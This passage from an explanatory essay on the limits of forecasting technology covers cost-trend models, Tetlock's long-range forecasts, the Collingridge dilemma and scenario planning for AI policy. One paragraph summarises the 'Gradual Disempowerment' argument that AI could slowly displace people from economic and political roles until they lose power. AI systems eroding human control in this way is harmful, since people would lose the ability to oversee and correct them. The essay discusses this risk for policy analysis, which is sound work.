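chance of at least one such surprise in T years = 1 − (1 − 0.05)^T

That gives a 23% chance that a forecast fails within five years and a 64% chance that it fails within 20. A forecast for 2031 would therefore probably hold, while one for 2046 probably would not. The near term can thus be dull and the long term unforeseeable even if the technology is no more surprising in any one year.

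The economist Luc Soete, who discussed Rosenberg's conference paper at the event, suspected that historians choose which technologies to study because their effects were surprising. The same kind of selection makes Amara's law look true. Rosenberg concedes that his evidence is anecdotal, but says he deliberately included many of the most important innovations of the 20th century. Soete also thought uncertainty differs between fields. Drug research proceeds largely by trial and error, while chip designers follow a fairly predictable path towards smaller parts.

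Rosenberg and Soete also disagreed about computers. Rosenberg suggested that the great economic benefits might still lie ahead, as they had with electricity, while Soete was growing suspicious of such analogies. American productivity growth had begun to speed up the year before. Rosenberg was right about the overall benefits, even though he insisted that nobody could foresee the uses. One correct guess is weak evidence, but it shows that forecasting a technology's total economic benefit is separate from forecasting its uses.

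### Can anyone predict future knowledge?

The philosopher Karl Popper thought the obstacle was logical. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history, and that nobody can scientifically predict what they will only discover later, because they would then know it already. So nobody can predict history to the extent that it depends on new knowledge. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated the point with a Stone Age person who predicts the invention of the wheel. To make the prediction, this person has to explain what a wheel is, which already amounts to inventing it.

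The argument still allows some kinds of prediction. A person can predict that someone will solve a problem without knowing the solution, as LEAP's panel did when it gave AI a 20% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2030. The forecast was too low, but it made sense. Popper also accepted conditional predictions, such as what will happen to sales if a tax rises. Existing knowledge can also rule out some futures. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who also commented on Rosenberg's paper, compared technology to biological evolution. Nobody can predict evolution in detail, but a biologist can safely say that a 300-pound insect would not survive.

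A lack of scientific knowledge doesn't explain all of Rosenberg's cases either. Albert Einstein had worked out the physics of the laser in 1916, more than 40 years before anyone built one. The lawyers at Bell Labs didn't know what engineers could make with lasers or what customers would want. Greenstein would add that this practical knowledge is scattered among thousands of firms and users. If it counts as knowledge in Popper's sense, his argument covers nearly everything on Rosenberg's list. But in that case the argument no longer strictly proves that prediction is impossible, because a shrewd person can sometimes guess what people will want. David Sarnoff, an immigrant with little education, imagined radio bringing news and music into every home, and later made it happen as head of the company RCA.

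But people in 1915 had no reliable way to tell Sarnoff's vision from all the others. Mokyr points out that past generations did not lack imagination. Many people in the 1940s and 1950s expected space travel to be common by the 1990s and feared that governments would use new technology to control everyone. Someone probably predicted almost every outcome, so the hard part is knowing in advance whom to believe.

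Popper's limit depends on how much new knowledge arrives during the forecast period. If recursive self-improvement produced decades' worth of research in a few years, forecasts for the 2030s would become as unreliable as forecasts for a much later date are now.

### Forecasting costs

A technology's cost is much easier to predict than its uses. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) assumed that costs fall at a steady percentage rate, with random yearly shocks that accumulate. The price of a watt of solar capacity fell from $256 in 1956 to 82 cents in 2013, a drop by a factor of about 2,330 after inflation. Coal's price has risen and fallen for 150 years with no long-term trend.

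Suppose a forecaster estimates the trend from m years of past data and extends it t years ahead. In the simplest version of the model, the expected squared error is about:

error variance = σ² × (t + t²/m)

The error is in logarithms, and σ measures how much the cost typically deviates from its trend in a single year, so σ = 0.1 means about 10%. The t term in the brackets comes from the yearly shocks, which accumulate. The t²/m term comes from estimating the trend slightly wrong, an error that recurs in every year of the forecast.

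With σ = 0.1 and 15 years of data, the bracket is 5 + 1.7 for a forecast five years ahead, so the typical error is 0.26 in logarithms, or a factor of 1.3. At 20 years the bracket is 20 + 26.7 and the typical error is a factor of 2.0. If a product costs $100 today and the trend is a fall of 10% a year, the forecast for 20 years' time is $12, and the actual cost will be between $6 and $24 about two times in three. That range is wide, but still useful for planning a factory.

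Farmer and Lafond tested the method by making about 6,400 forecasts for 53 technologies from many past dates, using only earlier data and looking up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the length of the forecast roughly as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, mainly because a good or bad year tends to be followed by another like it. Doubling the variance in the example raises the typical errors to factors of about 1.4 and 2.6.

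The test was also a little easier than real forecasting. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and left out 13 whose full records showed no clear improvement, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster in 1960 would not have known to leave it out. Experts also underestimated the cost of nuclear power in the United States by a factor of about three for several decades.

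Technologies that improve quickly are less predictable in absolute terms. The transistor's yearly variation was 0.24, so the simple formula gives a typical 20-year error of about a factor of five. But at the transistor's average rate of improvement, its cost would fall by a factor of about 22,000 in that time. A forecaster who was wrong by a factor of five would still have known that transistors would become thousands of times cheaper.

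A forecast like that would have corrected Watson's mistake, because it accounts for the crudeness of early machines, but it would not have helped with the rest of Rosenberg's list. When Bell Labs announced the transistor in 1948, the *New York Times* reported it in a regular radio column and suggested that it might improve hearing aids. A perfect price forecast could have shown readers when hearing aids would become cheap, but not that people would one day carry billions of transistors in their pockets to look at photographs. Such a forecast tracks one number for an existing product and doesn't identify uses that nobody has thought of yet. In 1956 the computer pioneer Howard Aiken still thought it would be an amazing coincidence if a machine designed to solve differential equations also suited a department store's billing.

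A cost forecast can indicate when a *known* use will become affordable. Farmer and Lafond show how to calculate the chance that solar power will become cheaper than a rival by a given year, but this requires knowing the rival. The prospects of communication satellites declined unexpectedly in the 1980s, when fibre-optic cables offered more capacity, and investors could not have foreseen this from records of satellite costs.

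### How accurate are forecasts for ten years or more?

Luke Muehlhauser studied long-range forecasting for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker whose grants can take decades to have an effect. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) concluded that we can learn very little from past forecasts, because hardly anyone made them in a form that others could grade. In 1964, forecasters predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast must be. Few forecasters gave probabilities, so we can't tell a confident mistake from a cautious one. Most had little reason to try hard, since nobody planned to check the results.

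Some forecasts were precise. One from 1980 put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. But population changes slowly, and simply extending the trend might have done as well. Muehlhauser rarely found forecasts compared with a simple method like that. He commissioned the Mullins study, whose forecasters beat its estimate for random guesses, but he does not find that estimate convincing, so the study may not show any forecasting skill.

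Better evidence comes from *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023). In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose forecasting tournaments made superforecasters famous, asked small groups of specialists and well-informed generalists for probabilities up to 25 years ahead. They estimated how likely countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers and, in 1997 only, how likely borders were to change. Tetlock and his colleagues scored the forecasts after the last deadline passed in 2022.

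A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), measures how well the forecasters distinguished events that happened from events that did not. A score of 1 means they gave every event that happened a higher probability than every event that did not, and guessing would score 0.5.

| Forecasts of | Made by | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | Specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
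| New nuclear powers | Generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Border changes | Both groups | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The specialists' nuclear forecasts were almost as good at 25 years as at five. On average, they gave Pakistan a 71% chance of becoming a declared nuclear power within 25 years, compared with the generalists' 51%. Being a specialist made no clear difference to forecasts about borders.

These scores contradict the view that all forecasts become worthless after a few years, but they rest on very little evidence. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. Specialists had also given Iran a 52% chance of becoming one. Tetlock and colleagues think the specialists' advantage would have disappeared if Iran had tested a bomb and its neighbours had followed. The researchers had also deliberately chosen slow-moving subjects to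 give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success.

They attribute the difference between the subjects to how regular the causes are, an explanation they take from the political scientist Daniel Treisman. A country needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a bomb, and a specialist can check for them. Borders change for too many unrelated reasons for a specialist to do the same. The falling cost of solar panels resembles the nuclear question, because the same process continues year after year. The uses of a new technology are more like borders, and are probably even harder to forecast. Tetlock gave his forecasters a list of 21 possible nuclear powers, but nobody in 1976 could have listed 21 possible uses of the microprocessor and been sure of including the important ones.

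### Forecasts that change what happens

Forecasts can come true because people act on them. Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling began as an observation about the industry. Sarma and colleagues describe how it became a shared plan. American chip companies based their joint roadmap on it, and each firm knew it would fall behind its rivals if it missed the next step. Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Transistors and memory chips are among Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies, so part of the regularity they found may come from companies keeping to a schedule. Such a trend could end if investors stopped believing in it.

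Forecasts can also prevent what they predict. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that there might one day be 25 or more nuclear powers, but in 2023 there were nine. Fears like his helped persuade governments to negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. Comparing the two numbers would make Kennedy's forecast look wrong, even though his warning may have helped prevent the outcome he feared.

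A forecast about AI could help bring about what it predicts or help prevent it. A prediction of rapid progress attracts money and talented staff, which speeds progress up, but it may also bring regulation that slows it down. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters and AI laboratories share friends and incentives, so their errors may coincide. Ten similar forecasts from people who talk to one another every week are much weaker evidence than ten independent ones.

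### Easy to steer before anyone knows where to

*The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explains why it is risky for a government to wait for a technology's effects to appear, even when waiting seems reasonable because nobody can foresee them. While a technology is new, changing it is cheap, but nobody knows what needs changing. By the time the harm is obvious, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was a British Royal Commission from the early years of the car, which thought cars' most serious problem was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Engineers could fix the dust, but the commission could not have planned for cities where most people need a car to get to work.

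American politicians described a similar trap in November 2026. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party examines Chinese open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and the owner of the coding tool Cursor use them for tasks such as customer assistance and programming. The committees' chairmen warn that once such a technology is embedded, removing it takes years and costs taxpayers billions of dollars. They cite network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which small and rural American phone companies kept buying because it was cheap and worked well.

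The Huawei and ZTE precedent shows how hard it is to remove an established technology, but the risk had been foreseen. A House committee warned about both companies in 2012, and phone companies bought their equipment anyway. An AI model should be easier to replace than a radio mast, because a company can often load another model onto the same computers and test whether its products still work. The House Homeland Security Committee makes a stronger point when it says that much of the use of Chinese models is hard to track. A company that does not know which of its suppliers rely on a Chinese model cannot remove it quickly.

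Gradual change can lead into the same trap on a much larger scale. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI slowly takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to look after people, and people will have less power to object, even if no AI system seizes control and every step seems sensible to whoever takes it. One reply is that slow change would give voters time to respond, and that people can keep their influence without being economically useful. Pensioners mostly do not work, yet politicians court them because they vote and own property. But the comparison is weaker for a society that needs almost nobody's work, because today's pensioners live in countries that still depend on workers, many of whom have elderly parents or expect to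 grow old themselves.

Collingridge advised choosing technologies and policies that are easy to reverse, so that mistakes matter less. Rosenberg reaches a similar conclusion about research. He criticises the American government for neglecting alternatives to nuclear power after the Second World War, including more efficient use of energy, but not for investing in nuclear power, even though it ran into many problems. A government that funds several approaches and decides in small steps will waste some money, but it does not have to know in advance which approach will work.

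### Planning without a date

Sarma and colleagues apply this thinking to AI. They advise governments to stop debating the most likely date for artificial general intelligence and to prepare for several possible futures, as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is. Some measures are useful in every scenario, such as hiring experts who can test AI systems. Others make sense only on a particular timetable, such as strict near-term safety rules if powerful AI will arrive soon, or leaving workers to adjust by themselves if it will not.

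Planners then choose indicators that show which scenario is becoming more likely. Sarma and colleagues suggest five areas to watch: reasoning on unfamiliar problems, the automation of AI research, economic value, spending on computing power, and abilities that matter for national security. Different policies should respond to different evidence. A model that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a security problem as soon as it exists, even if no company has adopted it. Help for displaced workers can wait until AI actually affects jobs. But the government must prepare to deliver that help beforehand, because better unemployment insurance takes years to legislate and set up.

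The last element is a trigger, an observation that planners agree in advance will make them reconsider their plans. Suppose a labour ministry is worried about young workers in occupations exposed to AI, whose numbers had fallen 19% behind those of other young workers by June 2026. The ministry could commit now to publishing a review of its training and benefits within 90 days if the gap reaches 30%. It would not need to forecast whether or when that will happen. It would have to decide in advance which data to use, because the gap is larger in the ADP payroll records than in national surveys, and an official who disliked the review could otherwise choose the smaller figure.

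Sarma and colleagues warn against triggers that automatically set off a policy. AI systems have passed professional exams and mastered tests that researchers expected to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Policymakers will find it hard to predict which threshold will matter or what the right response will be. A trigger that only requires a review avoids part of this problem, but policymakers can easily hold the review and do nothing.

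An indicator can also become less informative once people aim for it. The best score on MMLU, a set of exam questions used in the 2022 forecasting tournament, rose from about 43% in 2020 to 86% in 2023. After that, the leading models all scored close together near the top. Some of the improvement may have come from training data that included the questions. A government that had tied its plans to that score would soon have needed another test.

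Preparation also has drawbacks. Sarma and colleagues point out that fear of a catastrophe can justify almost any amount of spending on precautions, while no one can count the inventions that a badly designed rule prevents. Many of the institutions they recommend would not be ready in time if the forecasts with the shortest timelines are right.

Scenarios also contain only what someone has thought of. A planning team in 1995 could have written one scenario in which the internet spread quickly and another in which it spread slowly, and both would probably have left out its effect on taxi drivers. General preparations might still have helped. Unemployment insurance for self-employed people, for instance, would have been useful to drivers who lost their income, whatever the cause.
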